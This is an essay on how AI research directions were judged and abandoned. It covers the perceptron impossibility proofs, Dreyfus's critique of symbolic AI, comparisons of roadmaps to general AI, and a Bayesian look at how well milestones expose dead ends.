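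Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can decide whether the number of lit points in an image is odd or even only if at least one of its association units sees every point. This task is called parity, and exclusive-or is the two-point case. They also studied connectedness, which means deciding whether all the lit points belong to one figure. For this task, the number of points that at least one unit must see grows with the size of the image, and on a grid of 100 by 100 points it is many hundreds.

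They also studied perceptrons in which each association unit sees only a small circular area, and here the proof that connectedness is out of reach turns out to be the exclusive-or proof again. Take a long figure with two possible drawings of each end, and place the ends so far apart that no unit sees both. Choose the drawings so that the figure is in one piece only when exactly one end differs from the original. Let A and B be what the units at the two ends contribute to the output's total for the original drawings, A′ and B′ what they contribute for the alternatives, and C everything else, including the threshold. A correct perceptron would need:

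- original figure, in pieces: A + B + C ≤ 0
- one end changed, in one piece: A′ + B + C > 0
- other end changed, in one piece: A + B′ + C > 0
- both ends changed, in pieces: A′ + B′ + C ≤ 0

Adding the two middle lines and subtracting the top one gives A′ + B′ + C > 0, which contradicts the last line.

These results, published in 1969, still hold. But Minsky and Papert had proved no such limits for perceptrons with several layers of adjustable connections, which researchers already wanted to move to. They reported an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", said that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem, and allowed that someone might still discover a powerful learning theorem.

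David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, questioned whether the tasks mattered. In a 1970 review of the book, he pointed out that people cannot see whether a newspaper photograph contains an odd or even number of dots, or tell at a glance which of the two patterns on the book's cover is connected. Rosenblatt was trying to approximate human perception, so a machine that failed where people fail did not undermine his project.

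Block was right about perception, but people can still answer such questions by counting the dots or tracing the line, and a general AI would have to answer them too. It could use a separate step-by-step procedure, as people seem to do. The theorems therefore show that a single-layer perceptron with local units cannot be the whole of a general AI, but this falls far short of showing that neural networks are not worth pursuing.

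### How the perceptron debate closed

Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and found that most of the researchers who left neural networks did so before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* was published in 1969. The common account is that they left because the book showed them that neural networks could not work. Minsky had been arguing with Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s, and the main objections were well known by the mid-1960s. Of the three main American groups, only Rosenblatt's was still working on perceptrons when the book came out.

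Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University left neural network research mostly because it lacked a general method for training networks with several layers. It had a reliable learning rule for one layer and spent years looking for an equally general rule for more, but Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". The single-layer rule was working very well in adaptive antennas, and engineers elsewhere soon used it to cancel echoes on telephone lines, so Widrow moved to that kind of work. Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute lost the funding for its neural network machine in 1966 and started a robotics project based on symbolic AI.

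Rosenblatt knew about the difficulty too. His 1962 book listed fifteen open problems, including how to train the earlier layers of connections efficiently. Dreyfus and Dreyfus complain that, in their mathematics, Minsky and Papert ignored Rosenblatt's chapters on multilayer machines and a proof that one probabilistic training rule would converge. But Rosenblatt still counted efficient training as unsolved, so that rule was probably not a practical answer.

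Minsky and Papert also competed with the perceptron projects for funding, as they ran a laboratory devoted to symbolic AI. Papert acknowledged in 1988 that there was "some hostility" behind their research, and that they had partly wanted to stop funds going to work they saw as misleading. Rosenblatt's main sponsor, the US Office of Naval Research, gave grants of around $40,000 to $50,000. The defence agency ARPA could give millions, but it had chosen to fund symbolic AI. Marvin Denicoff, who funded AI research at the naval office, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before Minsky and Papert's book appeared.

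Denicoff also recalled how often researchers had said that one more year and one more million dollars would have been enough. To a funder, Rosenblatt's project must have looked much like the others whose researchers said this, and most of those projects probably deserved to end.

Olazaran argues that the belief that Minsky and Papert had refuted neural networks resulted from how the dispute ended, rather than causing it to end. Once symbolic AI had the money, computers and students, people remembered the theorems but not which machines they covered. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon cited the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence for the symbolic approach. This was weak evidence, because the main competitor had lost most of its funding and researchers.

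Minsky and Papert's accounts changed too. In a 1981 profile, Minsky said thousands of papers on perceptrons had been published, but "our book put a stop to those". In 1988, when neural networks were popular again, Papert wrote that the AI community had appropriated their work as a proof that neural networks were "universally bad".

The evidence for this history is good, but Olazaran interprets it through a sociological theory in which technical superiority is always an outcome of a controversy and never explains how it ended. Widrow's testimony fits that theory badly, because the failure to train deeper networks was a technical reason to leave the field. Progress had stalled, but nobody had shown that the stall would last.

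Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggest a further reason why researchers preferred symbolic AI. Its programs were proving theorems and solving puzzles easily, while perceptrons needed a huge amount of computation to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones. Researchers assumed that thinking was separate from pattern recognition and more important. They were judging the two approaches by how hard their tasks are for people, which is a poor guide to how hard they are for machines.

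### How backpropagation reopened the direction

In a network with hidden units, a wrong output does not show which connections caused it. If every unit is either fully on or fully off, a small change to one weight usually has no effect on the output, so it doesn't show which way to adjust that weight. Backpropagation avoids this by using units whose output varies smoothly. It runs an example through the network, measures the error at the output, and works backwards to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect that error. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

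Suppose the output is 0.4 too high, and the error is half the square of this difference. One connection carries an input of 1 to a hidden unit, which connects to the output unit with a weight of 2. If each unit responds to a small increase in its total input with a quarter of that increase, the effect of the first connection's weight on the error is 0.4 × 0.25 × 2 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.05. Because this is positive, raising the weight would increase the error, so the method lowers the weight a little. The same calculation works for every connection and any number of layers.

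Olazaran describes the Boltzmann machine, which David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski published in 1985, as the first successful solution to learning in multilayer networks. Backpropagation became widely accepted after David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams presented it in 1986. Others had worked on the idea earlier but met considerable resistance within AI. Minsky and Papert replied that the new methods had important limitations and that many of their own conclusions still held. Their theorems certainly still held, but they had never applied to these multilayer networks.

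Backpropagation has no guarantee like the one Rosenblatt proved for a single layer, and it can settle on weights that are not the best available. It revived research on multilayer networks because it worked well enough in practice. That research did not need the powerful convergence theorem Minsky and Papert had looked for.

Most researchers mistakenly abandoned neural networks for about 17 years, counting from the book's publication to 1986. Many of the few who continued in the 1970s were in Europe and closer to neuroscience and psychology than to AI. How much sooner the networks could have succeeded is unclear, since researchers also lacked the necessary hardware.

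### Dreyfus's case against symbolic AI

Symbolic AI also had a prominent critic while it was winning this contest. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) first reviewed the field's record and found early, dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulties. In 1957 Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Three years later the chess program he had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old beginner. Five US agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, but programs still could not use context to choose the right word.

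Dreyfus attributed these difficulties to the programs' lack of three human abilities. A chess player notices an undefended rook without checking each piece in turn, because cues at the edge of attention draw the eye to it ("fringe consciousness"). Someone solving a problem sees which features are essential. And a listener tolerates ambiguity, making the meaning of a sentence only as precise as the situation requires. Because a program had to work with separate, explicit pieces of information, he argued, it would have to search through an exponentially growing number of possibilities.

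Dreyfus used the example of betting on a horse to argue that the limit applied in principle, not just to current programs. The horse's age, its jockey and its past results are usually enough to go on, but sometimes the decisive fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program that checked every fact that might matter would never finish, and one that ignored some of them would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Adding a planning program to pick out the essential facts doesn't solve the problem, because that program also needs a way to tell which facts are essential. In language the problem becomes circular, because the meaning of each word depends on a context made up of other words.

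Dreyfus concluded that computers could handle simple associations and simple formal problems, such as the game of nim, but could make only limited progress on complex formal problems, such as chess, and none on everyday understanding. He argued that significant progress on either of the last two would require an entirely different kind of computer, whose only existing prototype was the human brain.

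The 1965 paper had a single target, the "associationist assumption" that all thinking consists of simple, determinate steps. By 1972, Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do*, had separated four assumptions:

- The biological assumption is that the brain processes information with something like on/off switches. The 1965 paper had already cited evidence that nerve cells add up graded signals before they fire.
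- The psychological assumption is that the mind works by applying rules to pieces of information. Newell and Simon had compared their General Problem Solver with a person thinking aloud about a logic problem and found five discrepancies. Dreyfus replied that Galileo could not have announced a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects.
- The epistemological assumption is that formal rules can reproduce all intelligent behaviour, even if people do not follow those rules themselves.
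- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate facts, each of which means the same thing in every situation.

An engineer can give up the first two assumptions without much loss, because a machine can get the same results without working like a brain or a mind. Symbolic AI depends much more on the epistemological and ontological assumptions. If people cannot write down the rules and facts that everyday behaviour requires, a program made of written rules and facts will keep encountering situations it cannot handle.

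### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had studied machine translation, supplied another objection to the field's optimism. *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) defines the first-step fallacy as treating limited early success as valid grounds for predicting ultimate success. Someone who climbs a hill has no reason to think they will reach the sky by climbing further. The 1965 paper made the same point about a man who climbs a tree and claims progress towards the moon. It also quoted Bar-Hillel's account of how the fallacy arose in machine translation. Researchers solved many problems in the first year and thought a working system was close, but they had solved the easiest problems, and the few that remained were very hard.

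Early success on easy problems does not show that a direction will eventually succeed, but it is no reason to expect failure either, because directions that succeed also begin with easy problems. A critic has to show that the remaining problems are of a different kind and that the current method does not lead to solving them. Dreyfus tried to show this with his classification of intelligent activities.

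### Papert's reply

*The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) is a long and often insulting memo written in reply to Dreyfus. Papert's main charge was that Dreyfus repeatedly took the failure of one algorithm as proof that no algorithm could solve the problem. Newell and Simon had openly reported technical difficulties with particular programs, and he said Dreyfus treated these as obstacles for all possible programs.

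Papert also objected that Dreyfus ignored quantities. A checkers player has about 7 legal moves on average and a chess player about 30. Looking six moves ahead means considering about 118,000 sequences in checkers and 729 million in chess, or roughly 6,200 times as many. Dreyfus had put the two games in different categories, but they differ in degree, and a faster machine or a better way of discarding bad moves can reduce the difference. Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of their first decade, without asking what a computer with a million times the capacity might do.

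Dreyfus's horse-race example does not show that machines are worse than people, because people also sometimes miss a decisive fact, such as an allergy or a quarrel. Papert thought Dreyfus had shown at most that computers could not have a superhuman intelligence that never overlooks anything, which general AI does not require. Proving that a limit exists somewhere does not help researchers unless they also know where it is.

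Dreyfus wrote in a paper that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert arranged for him to play one written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and the program won easily. Dreyfus protested that his sentence had described the state of the field and was not a prediction. That was a fair reading, but he had also suggested in the same paper that computers were near the limit of what they could do, and Greenblatt's program made this harder to believe.

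These objections are mostly right, but they do not show that symbolic AI could cope with everyday situations. More computing power helps a chess program, which can then examine more positions, much more than it helps a program whose authors do not know which facts to write down. Papert also insisted that programs were steadily improving, not stagnating, which was true of chess but a poor guide to what happened to symbolic AI over the next twenty years.

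### What Dreyfus got right and wrong

Dreyfus was right to doubt Simon's chess forecast, which was wrong by 30 years. He was also right that pattern recognition was a central problem and that everyday understanding would be very hard to put into explicit rules. The Cyc project tried to write down common sense, but the systems that now translate well and recognise ordinary images learned to do so from examples. The approach Dreyfus criticised stalled roughly where he expected, although this does not prove that nobody could ever write the rules.

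Dreyfus's argument about chess failed. He thought that programs without a human sense of where to look would always lose some games that people could win, although he admitted that in chess this was only a practical objection. Deep Blue later beat the world champion using the kind of search he thought inadequate.

Dreyfus's conclusion about digital computers was more completely wrong. He had said that the field needed a machine other than the digital computer, when it needed a different kind of program. Language models run on digital computers, and they handle ambiguous sentences and unfamiliar situations without anyone having listed the relevant facts.

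In his 1965 paper, Dreyfus drew a conclusion about everything a digital computer can run from evidence mostly about programs that manipulate explicit symbols. Rosenblatt was already using digital computers to simulate perceptrons, which don't work that way. Dreyfus conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system that processes information, including the brain, but he dismissed this as useless in practice because nobody knew the brain's equations and solving them would take far too long. But a simulation does not have to reproduce the brain's chemistry to be useful, and neural networks copy only a rough outline of how nerve cells connect.

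Dreyfus was slow to revise the broader conclusion. In 2012, the year of AlexNet's success, he still wrote that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI or that AI was even possible, a claim that later progress has weakened.

### When an impossibility argument justifies stopping

Minsky and Papert proved theorems about a narrow class of machines, while Dreyfus argued informally about a very broad one. Both led to conclusions that were too strong, so rigour alone does not prevent this error. A year before *Perceptrons* appeared, Papert had criticised Dreyfus for treating the failure of one algorithm as the failure of all. Many readers of *Perceptrons* then made the same mistake about neural networks, encouraged by the book's remark about sterility.

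Before an argument that an approach cannot work justifies abandoning it, its author should identify the smallest change to the system that would avoid the objection, and show that the changed system would fail too. Neither *Perceptrons* nor Dreyfus showed that the changed system would fail. For the single-layer perceptron, the change was adding a hidden layer, which Hawkins had described in print eight years before *Perceptrons* was published. For the programs Dreyfus criticised, it was having the program learn its own connections.

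Anyone arguing that an approach cannot work has to separate what a system cannot do from what nobody yet knows how to make it do. No single-layer network can ever compute exclusive-or. Multilayer networks always could, but researchers lacked a good way to find the weights. Widrow's group gave up looking for one about twenty years before backpropagation became widely known.

The argument also depends on the claim that general AI requires Y. This holds only if people can do Y to the standard demanded, and if the system needs the ability itself rather than getting it from another component. Computing parity (whether a count is odd or even) does not meet these conditions as a requirement on perception, and neither does never overlooking a relevant fact when betting on horse races.

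Finally, many claims that a system "cannot" do something mean that it would need too many resources. People who make such claims should state how fast the required resources grow and how much would be enough. Minsky and Papert did this for their theorems by showing how the required order grows with the size of the image. Dreyfus mentioned exponential growth but gave no figures, so nobody could tell whether the limit was ten years away or a thousand.

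An argument that falls short of these conditions can still help researchers decide where to work. Suppose that in 1960 a funder gives neural networks a 20% chance of success, split into two mutually exclusive possibilities: 5% for single-layer networks and 15% for multilayer ones. A proof then rules out the single-layer route. The chance for multilayer networks rises to 15 out of the remaining 95, or about 16%, so the overall chance for neural networks falls by only about four percentage points. By the earlier rule for when to continue, a success now has to be worth 5.3 times the cost of the further work instead of 4 times. Unless neural networks were already barely worth funding, the funder should stop paying for single-layer research and put the money into training hidden layers.

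Defenders of an approach should be equally specific. Block answered Minsky and Papert by saying that more complicated perceptrons might be "rich in behavioral possibilities", without saying which abilities to expect or when. He turned out to be right, but supporters of what Lakatos called a degenerating programme could have written the same sentence. Block could have given a more useful reply by naming the missing training method as the obstacle, choosing a task that single-layer networks provably could not do, and asking for enough money to keep a few people working on the problem.

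## Comparing roadmaps to general AI

Block's defence of perceptrons left out the steps between those machines and general AI. A roadmap fills this gap with an ordered plan of the abilities or technologies that its authors think are needed to get there. A single roadmap mostly shows what its authors believe, but by comparing several, researchers can look for abilities that every route needs and for research topics that don't lead to anything else.

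### How the comparison works

The most detailed plan for such comparisons came from GoodAI, a company in Prague that the video game developer Marek Rosa founded to build general AI. Rosa and Feyereisl wanted to collect the roadmaps of different research groups and describe them in terms that did not depend on any one design. In practice this takes about five steps:

1. Collect the roadmaps. Some groups have never written one, but the design of their system implies an order of work.
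2. Translate the stages into common terms. "Skill consolidation" in one roadmap and "continual learning" in another may be the same ability.
3. For each stage, write down which earlier stages it needs and which method, if any, the authors have for reaching it.
4. Mark the stages that several roadmaps share and the points where they branch.
5. Look for abilities that the roadmaps need but have no method for, and for stages that no later stage uses.

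Suppose three groups have published roadmaps, and a funder has translated them into this table. The numbers give the order of the stages.

| Ability | Robot group | Text group | Games group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle objects | 1: practise in a simulator | not listed | not listed |
| Follow instructions in ordinary language | 2: pair words with what the robot sees | 1: train on written text | 1: write grammar rules |
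| Beat champions at board games | not listed | not listed | 2: search through moves |
| Learn new skills without losing old ones | 3: replay old experiences | 2: keep written notes | 3: add a module for each skill |
| Carry out a plan that takes months | 4: no method | 3: no method | 4: no method |

All three groups need a system that follows instructions and learns without forgetting. A funder who can't choose between the routes can pay for work on these two abilities and expect some of it to be useful whichever route succeeds. Every group also lists the ability to make long plans, but nobody has a method for it. The games group's third stage builds on the ability to follow instructions, not on the board games, and no later stage uses the games either.

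The table also shows a disagreement that could be tested. Only the robot group thinks a system has to handle objects before it can learn language. A researcher could let one of two identical copies of a system practise with objects, then give both the same language lessons and see whether that copy learns faster.

None of this proves that the games group's direction is a dead end, since the group could drop the games and carry on. A gap in a roadmap is also inconclusive, because further work may fill it. A roadmap of AI in 1965 would have shown "train the hidden layers" as a stage without a method. This was a real obstacle for neural networks, but researchers eventually overcame it.

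### The 2009 workshop

Thirteen researchers met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville in October 2009 to draw a roadmap to general AI. The organisers, who included Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel, had chosen people whose main research was general AI. They hoped to agree on a path with milestones.

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) describes how the workshop group began by adopting John Laird and Robert Wray's list of 12 requirements for the design of a general system, such as learning continually and using large bodies of diverse knowledge. The group changed one requirement, that the system have a fixed structure for all tasks, to let the system change its own structure as long as no programmer had to rebuild it for a new task.

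Agreeing on a route was much harder because different approaches assumed different starting points, so the group first drew a landscape based on theories of how children develop. One axis followed Jean Piaget's stages, from an infant's senses and movements to an adult's abstract reasoning. The other followed Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn from other people and their culture. The group placed seven test scenarios on this landscape but drew no routes between them.

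Adams and colleagues also listed 14 areas of competence, including memory, planning and social interaction. They decided not to put them in order because they feared that doing so "would bias the road-mapping effort toward particular AGI approaches". Researchers in developmental robotics and deep learning often wanted to start with perception and movement, while those who favoured logic preferred to start with language and inference.

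This kept the rival schools working together, but it left out the information needed to compare routes. Unless researchers say which abilities depend on which, they can't identify a stage as a dead end. The group looked for gaps and found that it had neglected the appreciation of art, structured social interaction and complex tasks such as rescue work in its scenarios. But this meant only that these abilities lacked a good test, not that researchers lacked a method for achieving them.

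The organisers were disappointed. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) reports that the organisers struggled to get consensus on much at all, and that participants tended to favour roadmaps that fitted their own research. The organisers later compared general AI to a mountain with many paths to the top, where it is hard to tell from below which path is easiest.

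Researchers may favour their own route out of conviction rather than vanity. Someone who believes that perception comes first will build a system that starts with perception and recommend the same order to everyone else. But their roadmap then adds little to what the design of their system already shows.

One participant gave a more basic explanation within days of the meeting, in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. Nobody knew how intelligence worked, which parts of it were essential, or whether it rested on a few powerful principles or a huge collection of tricks. Without that knowledge, researchers can only guess at the dependencies between stages.

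### Two roadmaps that could be compared

Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015), researchers with Facebook AI Research, committed themselves to a more definite plan in *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*. They designed a simulated environment for teaching a learning program in stages. The program would receive and send only streams of bits. A scripted teacher would set it tasks and reward correct answers, at first for repeating characters and words, then for giving commands that moved it around a simple grid world. Next it would learn to break an order such as "find an apple" into steps, and to ask the teacher for directions when a search was taking too long. It would learn to read ordinary text near the end, shortly before it gained access to the internet.

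The key component was a long-term memory for skills, which the program could combine into new ones after seeing a single example. Mikolov and colleagues acknowledged that they had no concrete proposal for how to build such a machine, so in the terms of the table above, they had a detailed order of stages with a gap in the middle.

GoodAI began in January 2014 as a project inside Rosa's game studio and had 30 researchers by mid-2016. According to Rosa (2016), its primary approach a year earlier was a program called Brain Simulator. The roadmap started almost as a side project, but Rosa said in the AI Business interview *Marek Rosa and GoodAI* that it would help the company choose research directions more efficiently. The first version came out in November 2016.

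GoodAI's roadmap was a partly ordered list of skills. Programmers would build in a few very general ones, such as the capacity to reuse earlier skills, and the system would learn the rest in a set of lessons called the School for AI. The system would first copy simple general skills from a teacher, then learn language and explore on its own, and finally reach human level. Rosa and Feyereisl did not allow skipping ahead to a skill in the middle of the list. They counted chess as an open problem, although programs had long been able to beat the world champion, because those programs had not built their play on simpler skills learned earlier.

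### What the AI Roadmap Institute produced

In December 2016 GoodAI introduced its AI Roadmap Institute at a machine-learning conference in Barcelona. In a talk abstract from that year, Rosa promised a single visual summary of all the roadmaps, which the institute would constantly update.

*Consolidating the Search for General AI*, by Rosa and Feyereisl, included a short sample of the comparisons they expected to make every day. The sample compared GoodAI's School for AI with CommAI-env, a training environment based on the roadmap by Mikolov and colleagues. Both gave a system increasingly complex lessons, starting with tasks that people find very easy. The main difference was that the School for AI placed the system in a visual world, while CommAI-env only let it exchange messages.

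Rosa and Feyereisl concluded that the School for AI gave more direct support for connecting words with things. They added that the two environments complemented each other, because nobody had settled how much a system needs to make these connections to understand language. Their comparison was useful because it identified this research question behind a difference between the two roadmaps.

GoodAI's researchers also pointed out that any curriculum needs a way to generate tasks, measure their difficulty and put them in order. As far as they knew, nobody had discussed these problems for CommAI-env, and they suspected that an environment based on language would make difficulty harder to measure. But they had overlooked part of their rival's answer, which is an easy mistake to make when comparing a competitor's project with your own. Mikolov and colleagues had discussed ordering in their roadmap.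 They thought it would be hard to rank tasks by a measure of difficulty that held for every kind of learner, so they grouped related tasks into levels and let the program find its own order within each level.

The AI Roadmap Institute does not seem to have produced the summary map. GoodAI lists five events for the institute, all between December 2016 and May 2017. The institute's list of publications, GoodAI's *Proposals*, has three entries, two of them about avoiding a race between developers in which safety suffers. GoodAI's *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018) accompanies a visual roadmap drawn by the institute, but that roadmap depicts three hypothetical scenarios for the development of general AI and does not compare research routes. The institute's home page, GoodAI's *AI Roadmap Institute*, still describes the original aim of a common framework and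 language.

### Scenario network mapping

Gruetzemacher and Paradice blamed the 2009 disappointment partly on the technique. Ordinary technology roadmaps work well for an industry that knows what it wants to build, such as semiconductors, but they usually show one line of progress. Gruetzemacher and Paradice, in *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*, proposed adapting scenario network mapping, a planning method that can hold many intersecting routes. They recommended 15 to 20 experts and four workshops, which take about 16 hours in total:

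- In the first workshop, the experts identify the technologies behind current AI and vote on the most important recent milestones. For each one they draw an "event tree", with the milestone in the middle of a sheet of paper, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right.
- In the second, one group works forward from present technologies, while another starts from different visions of general AI and works backward.
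- In the third, they connect the trees with ribbon, vote on what to keep and look for gaps, which small groups then try to fill.
- In the fourth, they vote on the new links, settle the final map and add milestones for each technology.

The result is a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. The graph has one layer of technologies and one of milestones, and the experts can divide any point into smaller parts if they need more detail.

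A dead end on this graph would be a technology with no chain of arrows leading to general AI. This criterion is clear, but an arrow only means that one participant thought the step was possible and enough others agreed. A popular but mistaken idea could therefore connect a dead end to general AI. Voting could also remove an unpopular route that would have worked, and the small groups only fill gaps that someone has noticed. When Gruetzemacher and Paradice published the method, they had run only one development workshop, with early-career researchers, so it was still unknown how well the method identifies dead ends.

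### Later attempts

Other groups have mapped the field since then, mostly with different aims. The Computing Community Consortium (CCC), a US research body, held three workshops with the support of the scientific society AAAI. The resulting *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* covers integrated intelligence, meaningful interactions and self-aware learning, and calls for sustained investment in all three. Most schools of AI research fit under these broad headings, which helps when requesting funding but doesn't help researchers choose between the schools.

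Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, asked how anyone would know that a usable roadmap existed. They looked for the point at which the problem divides into well-defined parts that many engineers can work on at once, as building the atomic bomb did by 1942. They thought AI had probably not reached this point. Almost no leading laboratory or researcher had claimed to have a full engineering plan, and no laboratory had secured even billions of dollars a year in funding. But they allowed that the necessary ideas might already exist without being widely recognised, and that making systems like GPT-3 larger might be enough.

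Inferring a field's prospects from what laboratories and investors do amounts to comparing unwritten roadmaps. As with written roadmaps, the comparison will miss any route that all of them omit.

In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) work backwards from the dominant AI products. They ask which decisions led to these products, and which dead ends reveal alternatives that did not become dominant. Hindsight makes the routes easier to trace. However, developers may have abandoned a branch that could have worked, and the history of the successful products is not enough to tell whether an abandoned branch was really a dead end.

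### How much agreement is worth

Suppose a roadmap lists a necessary ability 90% of the time and an unnecessary one 30% of the time. Before reading any roadmaps, a funder thinks a certain ability has a 50% chance of being necessary. If three roadmaps list it independently, the probability rises to 0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.3³), or about 96%. If two of the listings were copied from the third, the funder has only one independent opinion, and the probability is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%.

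The real roadmaps were not independent. The 2009 workshop and GoodAI both used Piaget's account of child development to arrange abilities. GoodAI drew on the roadmap by Mikolov and colleagues for the idea that a system should learn to take praise and criticism through language. Mikolov and colleagues, like Adams and colleagues, referred to Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that researchers build a child's mind and educate it. So in agreeing that a machine should progress from easy lessons to hard ones, they were partly repeating one attractive idea. An idea can also spread because it is fashionable, without anyone copying a particular document.

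### The roadmaps and the systems of 2026

The most capable systems of 2026 are LLMs. Mikolov and colleagues anticipated much of what these systems can do in their roadmap. They wanted a machine that people could instruct in ordinary language and that would look things up on the internet, and they expected people to program computers by describing what they wanted. Fletcher and Khan cite Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, comparing the coding ability of its model Claude with that of its top engineers.

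The order of the stages was wrong, however. Mikolov and colleagues mentioned only in passing that a machine that could already read might learn more about words from large amounts of text. They thought it would be pointless, and perhaps misleading, to let a machine interact with people before it could solve basic problems in the simulated world. Developers of LLMs instead started with large amounts of text and skipped the simulated world.

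The roadmap also came close to ruling out the kind of network that succeeded. It favoured a system that grows new units as it learns. It considered "a non-growing model with immensely large capacity", but doubted that a useful structure would develop inside one. LLMs are usually networks of this kind, whose size developers fix before training. The roadmap included the main ingredients of the successful approach, but either put them in the wrong place or marked them as doubtful. A funder who followed it strictly might have committed a false abandonment.

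GoodAI's ordering had a similar problem. In the stage for simple general skills, Rosa and Feyereisl saw no need for specific facts such as the capital of the Czech Republic. A language model learns capitals, grammar and some patterns of reasoning from the same text at the same time. GPT-3 could pick up some new tasks from a few examples in its input, although OpenAI had not taught this as a separate stage. Most of the roadmaps included rapid learning from examples. The researchers were probably right that it mattered, but wrong to assume that it needed its own curriculum or a new kind of memory.

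This also weakens the search for gaps. An ability that no method yet produces may arrive as a by-product of work on something else, even if it looks like an obstacle on the roadmap.

AI also did not develop in the order that children do. On the 2009 landscape, a child's senses and movements come first and abstract reasoning last. *AGI Roadmap*, a personal list of milestones that maraoz last updated in November 2026, records that AI passed a professional bar exam in 2023 and finished a new, multi-hour computer task with little supervision in 2026. There was still no robot that could dress itself or make coffee in an unfamiliar home. The workshop's refusal to order its competences therefore looks wiser now than it did to its disappointed organisers, even though it made the map less useful for choosing between routes.

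The hardest item to judge is a lasting memory for new skills. Developers have given language models notes, files and searchable records, which partly serve as such a memory but lack the growing network that Mikolov and colleagues had in mind. Researchers still disagree about whether general AI needs more than this.

GoodAI moved away from its ordered list. Its *Roadmap* for 2021/22 has four research areas: learning to learn, lifelong learning, open-endedness (the capacity to keep developing without a fixed end point) and the ability of learned learning methods to work on new problems. Gradual learning remained as part of the second area. More recently, Rosa's biography describes work on video games and on autonomous agents, which might control game characters or swarms of drones.

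GoodAI's researchers replaced their own ordering within about five years. This is weak evidence that teaching machines through an ordered curriculum is a dead end, because a company can change course when it runs out of money or interest. But it does show that the original ordering would have been a poor reason for anyone else to abandon a direction that did not fit it.

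## Testing progress with milestones

A milestone is an intermediate achievement that researchers can test for and take as a sign of progress towards general AI. They can test for one without agreeing on the order in which a system's abilities should develop. A milestone helps to expose dead ends only if systems built on approaches that can lead to general AI reach it more often than systems built on approaches that can't. Winning at chess turned out to be a bad milestone because Deep Blue's makers could not readily apply their program to anything else.

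### What a pass and a failure are worth

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 research directions, 100 are sound, so each has a 10% chance of being sound before any test. Systems from the sound directions pass a milestone 90% of the time. The other 900 produce narrow systems, which do some tasks well but never become general, and 60% of these pass too. Since 90 sound systems and 540 narrow ones pass, a pass raises the chance that a direction is sound from 10% to only 14% (90 out of 630). If only 5% of narrow systems passed, 45 would pass, and the chance would rise to 67% (90 out of 135).

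Bayes' rule puts the calculation in one line:

P(sound | pass) = P(sound) × P(pass | sound) / [P(sound) × P(pass | sound) + P(narrow) × P(pass | narrow)]

For the first milestone this is (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6), or 0.14. Sound systems pass both milestones at the same rate, so the difference comes from how often narrow systems pass.

On the first milestone, 10 sound systems and 360 narrow ones fail, so a failure lowers the chance that a system is sound to 2.7%. On the second, 10 and 855 fail, which lowers it to 1.2%. Failing the easy milestone therefore lowers the chance almost as much as failing the hard one, even though passing it raises the chance only a little. How well a milestone exposes dead ends depends mainly on how rarely sound systems fail it. If half of them failed the hard milestone, a failure would lower the chance only to 5.5%.

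This is hard to arrange, because early systems from a good direction fail tests that later ones pass. A neural network built in 1990 would have failed almost any test on everyday photographs. So the 90% has to refer to systems at a particular stage of development, and the people working on a direction should say which stage before anyone runs the test.

### The seven scenarios

The participants in the 2009 workshop chose seven scenarios as milestones. Each scenario combines a set of tasks with an environment, because Adams and colleagues thought a task means little until one knows where a system has to do it and with what body.

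| Scenario | What the system has to do | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | Learn many new games from the picture, sound and score | Partly met, by language models |
| Preschool | Think like a young child in a real or virtual preschool | Unclear |
| Reading | Pass the reading tests of grade school, starting with picture books | Probably within reach of language models |
| Stories and scenes | Turn a story into a film sequence, or describe a film in words | Probably within reach of models that handle text and video |
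| School | Study in a high-school class through an avatar and get on with the pupils | Academic part within reach of language models, social part unclear |
| Coffee | Enter an unfamiliar home, find the kitchen and make coffee | Not met |
| Paid work | Learn to do most of the jobs that people do for pay | Not met |

For the first scenario, Adams and colleagues wanted games that the developers had never seen, and barred the system from looking at a game's code. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra came close to this in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model solved almost all of a hidden set of games without instructions. But those games are turn-based and quite simple, while the 2009 scenario goes up to three-dimensional action games such as Half-Life.

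The entries for reading, stories and school are partly guesses, and only a trial with the actual curriculum would settle them. The academic half of the school scenario is the safest guess. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. If a system can help with such a proof, it should manage a high-school textbook. However, Adams and colleagues also planned to survey the pupils about their artificial classmate and measure its effect on their learning.

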